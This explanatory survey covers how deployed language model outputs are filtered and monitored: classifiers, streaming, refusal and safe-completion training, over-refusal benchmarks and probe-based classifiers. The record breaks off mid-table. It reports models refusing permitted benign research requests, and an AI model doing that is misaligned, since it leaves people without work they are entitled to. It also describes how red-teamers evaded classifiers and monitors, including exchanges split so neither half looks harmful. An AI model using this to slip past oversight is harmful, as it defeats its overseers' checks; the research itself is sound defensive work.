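# Controlling and checking the outputs of deployed language models

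## What output control does and where it acts

A language model is a program that continues a prompt one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step, it computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one and adds it to the text. A company deploys a model by making it available to customers, who then receive its replies without any employee seeing them first. Output control is the work of keeping those replies accurate, safe and within the rules while the system runs.

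A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains the model. An operator builds a product on it, such as a bank's help desk, a tutoring site or the developer's own chat application. The user types the prompt. The developer and operator both write rules about what the model may output, and these rules make up the content policy. People at the company read hardly any of the traffic, so most of what the company knows about its model's replies comes from other programs. The central question of output control is how much the company can learn from those programs about replies that nobody reads.

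### The path of a request

Suppose a user asks a medical information chatbot how much of a common painkiller an adult can take. A sensible rule from the Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Guardrails* would block any reply that names a specific dose without proper context and a disclaimer.

Before the question reaches the model, the application adds a system prompt before it, a set of standing instructions from the operator that the user usually does not see. The rule about doses could be one of these instructions. The system prompt influences what the model writes but cannot block an output, so if the model does not follow the rule, a later step has to catch the result.

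The input check comes next. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one with Bedrock, its service for running models. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the system tests the prompt against all of the operator's input policies in parallel. If one triggers, the user gets a message the operator wrote in advance, the system discards the model's work, and the operator pays for the check but not for the model. The operator can still stop everything at this point because the user has seen nothing. But the check examines only the prompt, so it correctly passes the painkiller question, where any fault would be in the answer.

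While writing, the model may decline in its own words if it has been trained to, and some systems also monitor its internal state. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it computes each token. When the classifiers detect signs that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, the reply ends there. Otherwise, the text resumes. OpenAI uses this arrangement only for higher-risk uses.

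Many chat products stream their replies, showing the text as the model produces it. Streaming shortens the user's wait but gives the operator less control over what the user sees. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the system holds back each chunk of text until it has been scanned. In asynchronous mode, the system shows each chunk at once and scans it in the background, so the user may already have seen a bad chunk by the time the system blocks the ones after it. The system also cannot mask personal details in this mode. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* gives operators a similar choice and warns that violating text may briefly appear.

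A partial reply is also harder to judge than a complete one, as OpenAI's *Streaming API responses* cautions. Under the dosage rule, for example, the disclaimer may come in the last sentence. Some violations can be detected early. Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, labelled 29,000 prompts and replies for harmful content, token by token, and trained a monitor on them to judge unfinished text. On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a reply's tokens to come close to the accuracy of a check on the full text. This is encouraging for content that is harmful from its opening lines, but it doesn't help with rules that require something, such as a disclaimer, that may come at the end.

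The check of the finished reply has the most information to use. If the application has held the text back, the operator can still replace it, mask part of it or send it to a person for review. With streamed text, the result comes after the user has read the reply. For example, OpenAI's moderation models, which score text for harm, return scores for a streamed reply only once the full output exists.

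The remaining controls are the log and the later review, which can't recall the painkiller answer but can affect the next one. For example, the same account may have asked about larger and larger amounts in separate conversations, none of them alarming alone. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes automated systems that look for such patterns across conversations. An account that crosses a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review, sometimes a manual one, and in the worst cases a ban. The delay matters more when the model is an agent, which takes actions as well as writing text. OpenAI runs a monitor alongside Astra's agent work that can pause or end a conversation, but the company concedes that harmful actions can occur before the monitor acts.

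These stops also reach the operator's software in different forms, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three. An input that fails validation returns an error. When a classifier cuts off a stream, the response counts as a success but is marked "refusal", and it may already contain some text. When the model itself declines, the operator receives ordinary prose with no marker. An operator who counts only errors will therefore miss the other two kinds, and counting the model's own refusals requires a person or another program to check the replies.

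### Three aims that come apart

Accuracy, safety and compliance with policy sound like parts of one virtue. A reply can have any two of them and lack the third.

Whether an output is accurate, whether it is harmful, and whether the operator allows it are separate questions. If a user asks why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing, the model may find the fault and explain how to fix it, and the reply may be dangerous because it is accurate. OpenAI includes this kind of troubleshooting in the dual-use help (help that serves both legitimate and harmful ends) that it restricts in biology. A chatbot that gives the wrong publication year for a novel is inaccurate but harms nobody. A bank's assistant that correctly tells a customer a rival bank pays more interest on savings does no harm either, but it breaks the bank's rule against discussing competitors. AWS lets operators block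 such subjects with a setting called denied topics, and it also offers filters for particular words.

A check built for one aim will usually miss failures of other kinds. OpenAI's moderation models score thirteen categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None covers falsehood or a bank's preferences about mentioning competitors, so an output that gave a wrong year or quoted a rival's interest rate would pass with low scores even when the models worked as designed. Google advises developers to have classifiers for all of their content policies, and to train their own where no ready-made one fits.

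The aims also require different information. To check whether a reply is true, a checker generally needs a source outside the exchange, such as a reference work or a database. Safety depends on what somebody could do with the reply. Compliance depends on the wording of the rule, and sometimes on facts about the operator. The Alan Turing Institute gives the example of a financial assistant that must not produce unauthorised securities advice. The same sentence could be proper from a firm with the right licence, and the text doesn't show whether the operator has one.

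### Training, runtime checks and evidence

Developers control a model's outputs through training and runtime checks. Training changes the model before release so that it tends to answer well and to decline requests it should not fulfill. Runtime checks act on each exchange as it happens, without changing the model. In a post on preparing Astra for release, OpenAI lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection as layers of a single approach.

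Test results often cover only one layer of control. OpenAI runs its main content tests on Astra without the surrounding safeguards, to see how the model behaves unaided. The model alone scored 0.998 out of 1 for safe replies to severe biological requests and 0.970 for dual-use requests. These scores reflect the model's training and don't measure how the full system performs, which could let fewer harmful replies through but block more legitimate questions.

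Two layers help most when they fail on different cases. If a model wrongly answers 2 in 100 harmful requests, a classifier misses 5 in 100 harmful replies, and the failures are independent, then 1 in 1,000 harmful requests gets past both. If the classifier misses exactly the harmful replies the model gives, it adds nothing. OpenAI trains Astra's biological refusals separately from the classifiers for this reason.

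OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 suggest that checks on the prompt and the generated text can miss many of the same cases. On a set of hard biology cases, OpenAI reports that its monitoring system caught 87.7% at the prompt, 89.7% at the generated text and 94.8% overall. Assuming these percentages refer to the same cases, unrelated misses would have let about 1.3% escape both checks, but 5.2% escaped. In cybersecurity, the system caught 74.9% at the prompt and 79.8% at the generated text, so unrelated misses would have let about 5% escape, but 19.4% did. Some overlap is expected because both checks belong to one monitoring system. Training them separately should reduce the overlap but would not guarantee independence, especially against an attacker searching for a prompt that gets past every layer.

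Neither training nor runtime checks automatically provide evidence that the controls work. Assessors use the term "assurance" for justified confidence that a system does what its owner claims, and they may present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The Alan Turing Institute counts runtime checks as a source of such evidence because they produce logs of blocked content, incident reports and error rates. However, a log of blocked replies contains only what the classifier flagged, and a violation it missed looks like an ordinary reply. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies to a log with few or no blocked replies.

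### The four outcomes of a check

An output classifier is an automated check, separate from the model, that scores each reply for how likely it is to violate the policy. The operator sets a threshold, and the classifier flags any reply that scores above it. There are four possible outcomes, because a reply may or may not violate the policy and the classifier may or may not flag it.

| | The exchange violates the policy | The policy allows the exchange |
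|---|---|---|
| **The classifier flags it** | Violation caught | False positive: an allowed exchange flagged |
| **The classifier does not flag it** | False negative: a violation missed | Allowed exchange passes |

Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also flags more allowed exchanges, and raising it does the reverse. No threshold eliminates both errors, because real classifiers score some allowed exchanges at least as high as some violations. Google reminds developers that over-filtering can also cause harm and advises them to review those cases too. Because violations are rare in most traffic, even a low false positive rate can produce more wrong flags than correct ones.

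Whether a classifier's score indicates a violation depends on the developer's policy. In one of OpenAI's examples, a single frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.7 would flag it. That flag is a false positive for a film archive but may be correct for a primary-school tutor. OpenAI also notes that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing, and tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions.

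### Why the check has to be cheaper than the model

Every check adds delay and expense to every exchange, including the great majority that are harmless. The Alan Turing Institute puts the delay at 50 to 200 milliseconds and the added infrastructure cost at 20 to 50%. More thorough checks cost more. *PGuard* (2026) found that running a second large model as a guard raised the cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times that of the model alone. OpenAI has said that in some launches up to 16% of its total computing went to safety reasoning, in which a slower model works through whether an output breaks the rules.

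A check can use less computation than the model because reading text takes less work than writing it. The model has to produce its reply one token at a time, perhaps hundreds of them, while a check can read the text in one pass and return a single token that means allow or block. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses this to keep nine out of ten calls to its check under about 61 milliseconds. To achieve this speed, the check limits prompt length, and the system rejects longer prompts, 2.1% of the total, without examining them. A check can also reuse computation that the model has already done. *PGuard* does this, and on text it slightly outscored a separate guard model while adding 3.6% overhead.

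The other common way to save compute is to check in two stages, running a fast classifier on everything and a slower one on whatever the first flags. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system at Anthropic increased compute by 23%. In one of the paper's two-stage designs, only about a tenth of the traffic reached the slower classifier, and the final version used less than a fortieth of the compute of a single classifier that read every exchange in full. However, the slower classifier does not check exchanges that the fast one passes, so it cannot catch what the fast one misses.

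A small program therefore has to recognise danger in text written by a much more capable one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that this gap is inherent in filtering, because a filter as capable as the model could replace it and would then need a filter of its own. Under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that for some models no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Roughly, an attacker hides the harmful request in a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computing to solve, and only the model has enough time to solve it. They prove a similar result for outputs in a setting where the harm of an answer is itself hard to judge, and there even a filter with more computing time than the model can fail.

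Ball and colleagues admit that the models in their prompt-filter proof may behave in contrived ways. Their proofs rule out a filter that works for every possible model, but they do not give an error rate for any classifier now in use. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise from the text. Filtering is harder when recognising the harm takes expertise, and models can write more replies of this kind as they improve.

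## Refusals, partial answers and over-refusal

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines all or part of a request, which it does because training has made declining a likely continuation of the prompt. A block occurs when a classifier outside the model stops the exchange. Users may not notice the difference, but developers need to, because retraining the model will not fix a classifier that blocks too much.

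Classifier blocks can make up a large share of apparent refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 test prompts to six models in August 2026. Most of the prompts were harmless but sounded dangerous, and the codes returned with each response showed whether a classifier had intervened. Anthropic's Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, and the provider's classifier blocked another 794 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,029 refusals and had 146 blocks. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 wrote 1,990 refusals and had only one filter event. Counting every missing answer as a refusal would make Opus 5 appear to refuse about twice as often as it does.

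If the model declines a request that the policy allows, the mistake is called over-refusal, and if a classifier blocks that request, it is called a false positive.

### Refusal training

The older way to produce refusals is to train the model to comply fully with prompts judged safe and refuse those judged unsafe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for earlier ChatGPT models. Under OpenAI's old policy on illicit behaviour, the model refused outright if the prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or came too close to seeking them.

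Refusal training works when users state their purpose, but it works badly when the prompt leaves the purpose unclear. Yuan and colleagues show this with two prompts that request the same technical figures for a hazardous procedure. The first is worded like an engineering exercise, while the second sounds more like it comes from someone who intends to carry out the procedure. OpenAI's o3, which has refusal training, answered the first in full and refused the second in one sentence. The refusal protected very little, since anyone could get the same figures by wording the request like the first prompt.

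A question about a dual-use subject, such as a virus, may come from a student or from someone planning an attack. A general answer may be enough for the student without helping the attacker much. If the model can only refuse or answer in full, the people who write the policy must either turn away many students or accept that the model will sometimes give dangerous detail. Users can also deliberately get around trained refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to output what its safeguards should stop.

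### Safe-completion training

OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5, is to judge the reply instead of the request. In a safe-completion, the model helps as far as the policy allows and leaves out the restricted detail. The training has two stages.

The first stage is supervised, meaning that the model learns by imitating good examples. Every training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what makes an output safe or unsafe. OpenAI adds the specification to the prompt, instructs a model to consult it, and records the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which also has the specification, filters out the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the specification from the prompts and trains on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to apply the rules without being shown them.

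OpenAI had already used this procedure for o3, with an instruction to decide between complying and refusing. The new instruction offers three response modes:

- a direct answer, when the request is harmless
- a safe-completion, when the policy restricts the content without forbidding it, in which case the model gives general guidance that nobody could follow as a procedure
- a refusal with redirection, when the model cannot safely meet even part of the request, in which case it briefly explains why and suggests something else

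The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes many replies, each reply gets a score, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. One scoring model rates helpfulness, *h*, and another rates safety, *s*, both from 0 to 1. A severe or definite violation gets a safety score of 0, a borderline one gets something in between, and full compliance gets 1. The reward *r* is the product:

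r = h × s

A reply is directly helpful if it does what the user asked, and indirectly helpful if it offers relevant alternatives or a clear, well-reasoned refusal. Either kind of reply can receive a high *h*.

Suppose a user asks a question whose general answer is acceptable but whose operating details are not. These scores are invented for illustration:

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Reward (r) |
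|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, with the restricted detail | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The full answer and the bare refusal get the same score, and the partial answer scores higher than both. Multiplying the two scores matters most for the worst replies. A perfectly helpful reply with a severe violation gets 0 when the scores are multiplied. If they were added, it would get 1.0, the same as a safe but useless reply.

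The policy is still not a hard limit under this formula. A reply that scores 0.9 on both counts receives a reward of 0.81, more than the fully compliant partial answer in the table. Training can therefore reward a slight violation if it makes the reply helpful enough, and how often that happens depends on how heavily the safety scorer penalizes small violations.

OpenAI also had to rewrite the policy, because a rule about which requests to refuse is little help in judging a reply. The new test for illicit behaviour is whether the reply provides "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act, for example through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting or sensitive data. A question about how car thieves work now gets a broad overview of commonly known methods, whereas the old policy required a refusal if the prompt was too close to a request for instructions.

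### What OpenAI's experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The first was a controlled pair with a setup like that of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. One model had refusal training and the other had safe-completion training, but the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data were the same. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, both publicly released. These two also differ in architecture, data and general ability, so a gap between them can't be attributed to safety training alone.

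The prompts came from real ChatGPT traffic. About 9,000 of them were on safety-related subjects, and two-thirds of these concerned illicit behaviour. Each model answered each prompt four times. A reasoning model then sorted the prompts by apparent intent (benign, dual-use or malicious), marked each reply safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In the controlled comparison, the two models were about equally safe on benign prompts, and the safe-completion model was slightly more helpful. On dual-use prompts, the safe-completion model was safer and slightly more helpful. On malicious prompts, the two were similarly safe overall, but the safe-completion model scored more than one point higher on helpfulness. GPT-5 was safer than o3 on all three kinds of prompt, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

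Much of the jump in helpfulness on malicious prompts follows from the scale. A bare refusal scores 1, a reply that offers safety education scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives scores 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by explaining its refusals and suggesting something else, without answering any more of the request. The training rewards this behavior, so the jump is good evidence that the model learned it. The small gain on dual-use prompts and the improvement in safety that came with it are more relevant to a user with a legitimate question on a sensitive subject.

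In one category, malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair was slightly less safe than the other model. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably of low severity, which would fit a reward that allows small violations.

Unsafe replies became less severe in general. A further test used 620 prompts related to biological risk, including some harmless ones that resembled dangerous requests. The two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe on these prompts, and the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness. Of GPT-5's unsafe replies, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

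Models assigned all these grades, and a grading model could make the same mistakes as the models that supplied the training rewards. OpenAI therefore had people compare replies to 2,000 of the prompts about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers on each comparison. The reviewers didn't know which model had written which reply, and they judged safety without seeing OpenAI's policy. For the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply more helpful in 30%. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the pair isolates the training method and the reviewers weren't applying OpenAI's own policy. The prompts are private, however, so outsiders cannot rerun the comparison.

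### When partial answers leak

A longer reply gives a model more chances to produce something it shouldn't. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *ALTSTEER* when they steered small open models from bare refusals towards safe alternatives. They added two patterns to the model's internal activations as it generated a reply, one associated with refusing and one with offering alternatives, without retraining the model. The refusal pattern faded over the course of the reply while the alternatives pattern grew stronger.

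With steering, Meta's Llama-3.1 offered an alternative in 74.6% of its replies to harmful requests, up from 24.5%. But the share of those alternatives that contained unsafe material also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. As a share of all replies to harmful requests, unsafe alternatives therefore rose from about 2% to about 13%, while safe ones rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. This is a large improvement if a bare refusal counts as a failure, but not worthwhile if unsafe material is much worse than a refusal.

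The refusal at the start of the reply made a difference. When Kwon and colleagues used the second pattern alone, 24.9% of alternatives leaked. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, offered alternatives in 89.8% of its replies before any steering, and only 6.1% of them leaked. So a model can offer alternatives often without leaking often, as OpenAI's controlled pair also suggests. But an operator can't assume that a partial answer is safe, and counting refusals won't reveal the leaks.

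### Intent and combined answers

Judging the reply instead of the request is open to two objections. Someone could combine a dozen general answers, each harmless by itself, into something harmful that none of them contained. A rule about outputs also seems to ignore intent, which matters morally and practically because the same paragraph may be useful to a safety inspector and dangerous in the hands of an arsonist.

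Intent still matters under OpenAI's policy. If a user clearly states a wish to do harm, the model should politely decline, even if it could give the same general information to anyone else. When the purpose is unclear, the main evidence is the wording of the request. The user controls that wording, which is a good reason not to let it determine how much detail the model gives.

The reply is weaker in the case of an honest expert. When GPT-5 received the neutral version of the hazardous request that o3 had answered in full, it withheld the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. A licensed technician would have found o3's answer more useful. The exception for stated intent also applies only to people who state their intent, and they are probably not the most careful attackers.

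Refusal training protects no better than safe-completion training against someone who combines several answers. A refusal-trained model that judges each request by how it sounds will fully answer a series of innocent-sounding questions, whereas a safe-completion model at least leaves the operating detail out of every answer. But scoring a single reply doesn't account for what the same person learned in another conversation, which limits any guarantee based on checking exchanges one at a time.

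### The October 2026 Model Spec

Over-refusal is a mistake only relative to some policy, so it matters who writes the policy and what it contains. OpenAI publishes the general part of its policy as the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. When the company introduced an earlier version in *sharing the latest model spec*, it said the "Stay in bounds" section was meant to cover every reason its models should refuse.

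On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It did so because, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimisation as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

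The revision seems to have changed less than the new headings suggest. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and finds the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. The new text does add guidance on reading intent. The model should look past the literal request, but it should not be a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because that would replace the user's judgement with its own. The passage is about helping people in general, but the same difficulty applies to refusals. A model may turn away an honest user on suspicion if it reads too much into a prompt, or miss a threat if it reads too little.

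Mowshowitz also complains that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the new examples, so they are little help with difficult cases. If he is right, this is a serious problem, because difficult cases are where models with similar values will behave differently. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so someone has to test a model to find out how often it refuses what its policy allows.

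### Measuring over-refusal

The usual test for over-refusal is a list of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model that has learned to react to the word "kill" may refuse it. XSTest, from 2023, was the first benchmark of this kind, with 250 handwritten safe prompts in ten categories. OR-Bench later used 80,000 prompts and found, across 32 models, that those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

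XSTest is now of little use for measuring over-refusal in leading models. In Jordan's August 2026 run, the six models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its prompts. On FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals, the same models refused between 15.2% and 45.2%. A developer could therefore report almost no over-refusal or a great deal of it for the same model, depending on the test it chose.

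Refusals are also hard to count accurately. The simplest method looks for stock phrases at the start of the reply. It counted 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies to Jordan's prompts as refusals, while two judge models that assessed the replies themselves gave 20.9%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers anyway. For Opus 5, the method undercounted refusals, giving 7.0% against the judges' 11.5%, because that model declines in a more conversational style.

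A model may also respond differently when given the same prompt again. Jordan sent each refused prompt four more times, excluding the harmful ones. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of these prompts got a mix of answers and refusals. The range rose to between 22% and 35% under a looser rule for replies the judges disagreed on. A single run gives a fair estimate of a model's overall refusal rate but poorly predicts how it will respond to a particular question.

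Harmless prompts alone can't show whether a model refuses too much or is cautious in general. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) therefore used 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. Each set keeps the task the same and changes only the target: an ordinary human protein (benign), a protein from a dangerous pathogen (borderline), or one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins (dual-use). In May 2026 they put every prompt to 19 models five times and had judge models label the replies. They also wrote 15 requests with an openly harmful aim, which any well-trained model should refuse. The table gives the percentage refused for six of the models.

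| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The first four models refused all the openly harmful requests, but their refusal rates for benign research questions ranged from 3% to more than 90%. On these prompts, the models that refused the most benign questions blocked no more harmful requests than Grok did. Mistral refused few benign prompts, but it refused almost none of the others either. Between Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts rose from 32.9% to 76.6%, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%.

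These rates include both the model's own refusals and blocks by the provider. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason label. They take this as a sign that the refusals came from a filter with a few standard messages rather than from a model weighing each case. Much of the 76.6% may therefore be classifier false positives.

Each model's summary score is its refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus its refusal rate on benign prompts. Grok scores highest, at 79 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 13. This score treats every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though these prompts describe legitimate research. One is a request for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, which is also how an antidote might work. Gemini answered most of the dual-use prompts but refused 96% of the openly harmful ones. The benchmark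 includes no policy on which dual-use requests a model should refuse, so it cannot show whether Gemini was too lenient.

Partial answers make any single rate harder to interpret. In the main test, 15.8% of replies addressed the task but left out something substantial, and nine of the 18 leading models often responded to dual-use prompts this way. A simple count of refusals groups these replies with full answers. Other tests use different categories. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for instance, follows OR-Bench in sorting replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, and counts both kinds of refusal as over-refusal. This is reasonable for a question about stopping a Python program, where the user should get the whole answer. But a grader that applied the same labels to dual-use prompts could mark a safe-completion as a failure for leaving out what the policy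 restricts.

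## Output classifiers and how they are built

A classifier that stops advice on chemical weapons has to learn from thousands of examples of such advice, but a developer starts with very few. Real requests for it are rare, and writing the dangerous answers by hand would be slow and unsafe. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had language models write the examples from a set of rules. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues used the same method to build Anthropic a system that takes much less compute to run.

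### From written rules to training examples

The rules are written as a constitution, a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. In the constitution for chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. The restricted list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting false positives, because without it a classifier can learn to flag chemistry in general.

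The team then turns the constitution into a classifier in four steps:

1. A model with no training in refusal writes requests that cover every category, and then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and adding known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
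3. The team adds a large pool of harmless exchanges from outside contractors. It uses no customer conversations for this.
4. The team fine-tunes a language model on the result, which means training an existing model further on one task.

If the policy changes, the team can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

Sharma and colleagues trained one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The reply classifier scores the reply after every token, and the system cuts off the reply once a score passes the threshold. In training, the classifier predicted at each token whether the complete reply would be harmful. This target is awkward because a harmful reply often opens with harmless words.

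The first version was very hard to break but too strict to be usable. Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team it, which means trying to make its safeguards fail. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours. They looked for a universal jailbreak, which works on most or all of the restricted requests in a domain, and Anthropic paid up to $15,000 for a successful report. None of the 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But this version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, and a classifier that strict will stop many attacks because it blocks so many requests overall.

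One jailbreak report had seemed to answer every question, but Sharma and colleagues traced this to a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the reply. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary for general readers, mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty programme on this generation of classifiers, but does not make clear whether it was the same case.

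For the improved version, the team used a smaller model, wrote a longer list of permitted content and reset the thresholds. This version covered only chemical weapons, and the team tested it with automated attacks instead of human red-teamers. The share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. On 5,000 sampled Claude.ai conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, a net increase of 19 refused conversations.

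### Reading the reply with its prompt

A classifier that reads only a chatbot's reply must give "Yes, double it" the same score whether the user asked about a cake recipe or a dose of painkillers, even though the reply is harmless in the first case and dangerous in the second. A classifier that reads only the prompt has to predict what the model will write. Cunningham and colleagues found that red-teamers could get past Anthropic's older pair of classifiers with exchanges in which neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful alone.

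These attacks tend to make the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the gap between the two results suggests that somebody could find an attack that reduces the model's capability less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. It checks the prompt first, then reads the reply in small batches of tokens as the model writes, each time in the context of everything before it. It needed no special training, because the existing prompt classifier already worked well on whole exchanges. However, it used about 50% more compute than the older system, which had read replies with a smaller model.

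Cunningham and colleagues again paid outside red-teamers to attack each design, this time with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They count a finding as high-risk if one attack gets answers to more than five of the eight questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red-teamers made 13 high-risk findings in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions, and the people who devised them reported an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier got answers to all eight, and it took 100 hours.

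### The cascade

To reduce the computing needed, the team put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. A flag from the small classifier leads to a closer check instead of a refusal, so a mistaken flag uses some extra computing but does not affect the user. The team could therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch nearly all the attacks from earlier internal testing.

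The small classifier reads every exchange and uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, which reads only about a tenth of the traffic. On average, the cascade therefore uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the large classifier on every exchange. The small classifier accounts for more than three-quarters of that, so any further large saving had to come from replacing it with something that uses almost no compute.

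### The probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input instead of its text, and it adds only its own arithmetic to the computation the model already does. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

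The probe multiplies each activation at token *t* by a learned weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a raw score, *zₜ*, called a logit. A positive logit means the exchange is more likely harmful than harmless. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts a logit into a probability.

Single tokens can produce freak scores, and one flag is enough to end a reply. In training, the team therefore averages the logits over a window of the last *M* tokens:

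sₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

The smoothed score is the average over the last *M* = 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the fifteen before it score −4, the smoothed score is −3.25, so the spike alone triggers nothing. Harmful text should raise the average by keeping scores high over many tokens. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

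The harder problem is that each training exchange has a single label, harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph, and then one turns harmful and the other doesn't. The activations over the shared paragraph are identical, so the probe must score it identically in both. If training penalises the score at every token for differing from the exchange's label, the probe minimises the total penalty by giving a probability of 0.5 throughout the paragraph. It would learn to assign higher scores to ordinary openings because harmful text sometimes follows them, and in a live system this could cut off replies that would have stayed harmless.

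Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving the tokens unequal weights in the loss, the number that training tries to make small:

L = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(sₜ))

wₜ = exp(sₜ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is the usual penalty for a wrong probability, and equals −ln σ(s) when the exchange is harmful and −ln(1 − σ(s)) when it is harmless. The weights add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how strongly they are concentrated on the highest scores. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the most suspicious token, while a very large τ gives all tokens nearly equal weight. The team used τ = 1.

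The following table applies the formula to an invented exchange with only four positions, two of them in a harmless opening.

| Position | Smoothed score | Weight | Penalty if the exchange is harmful | Penalty if the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
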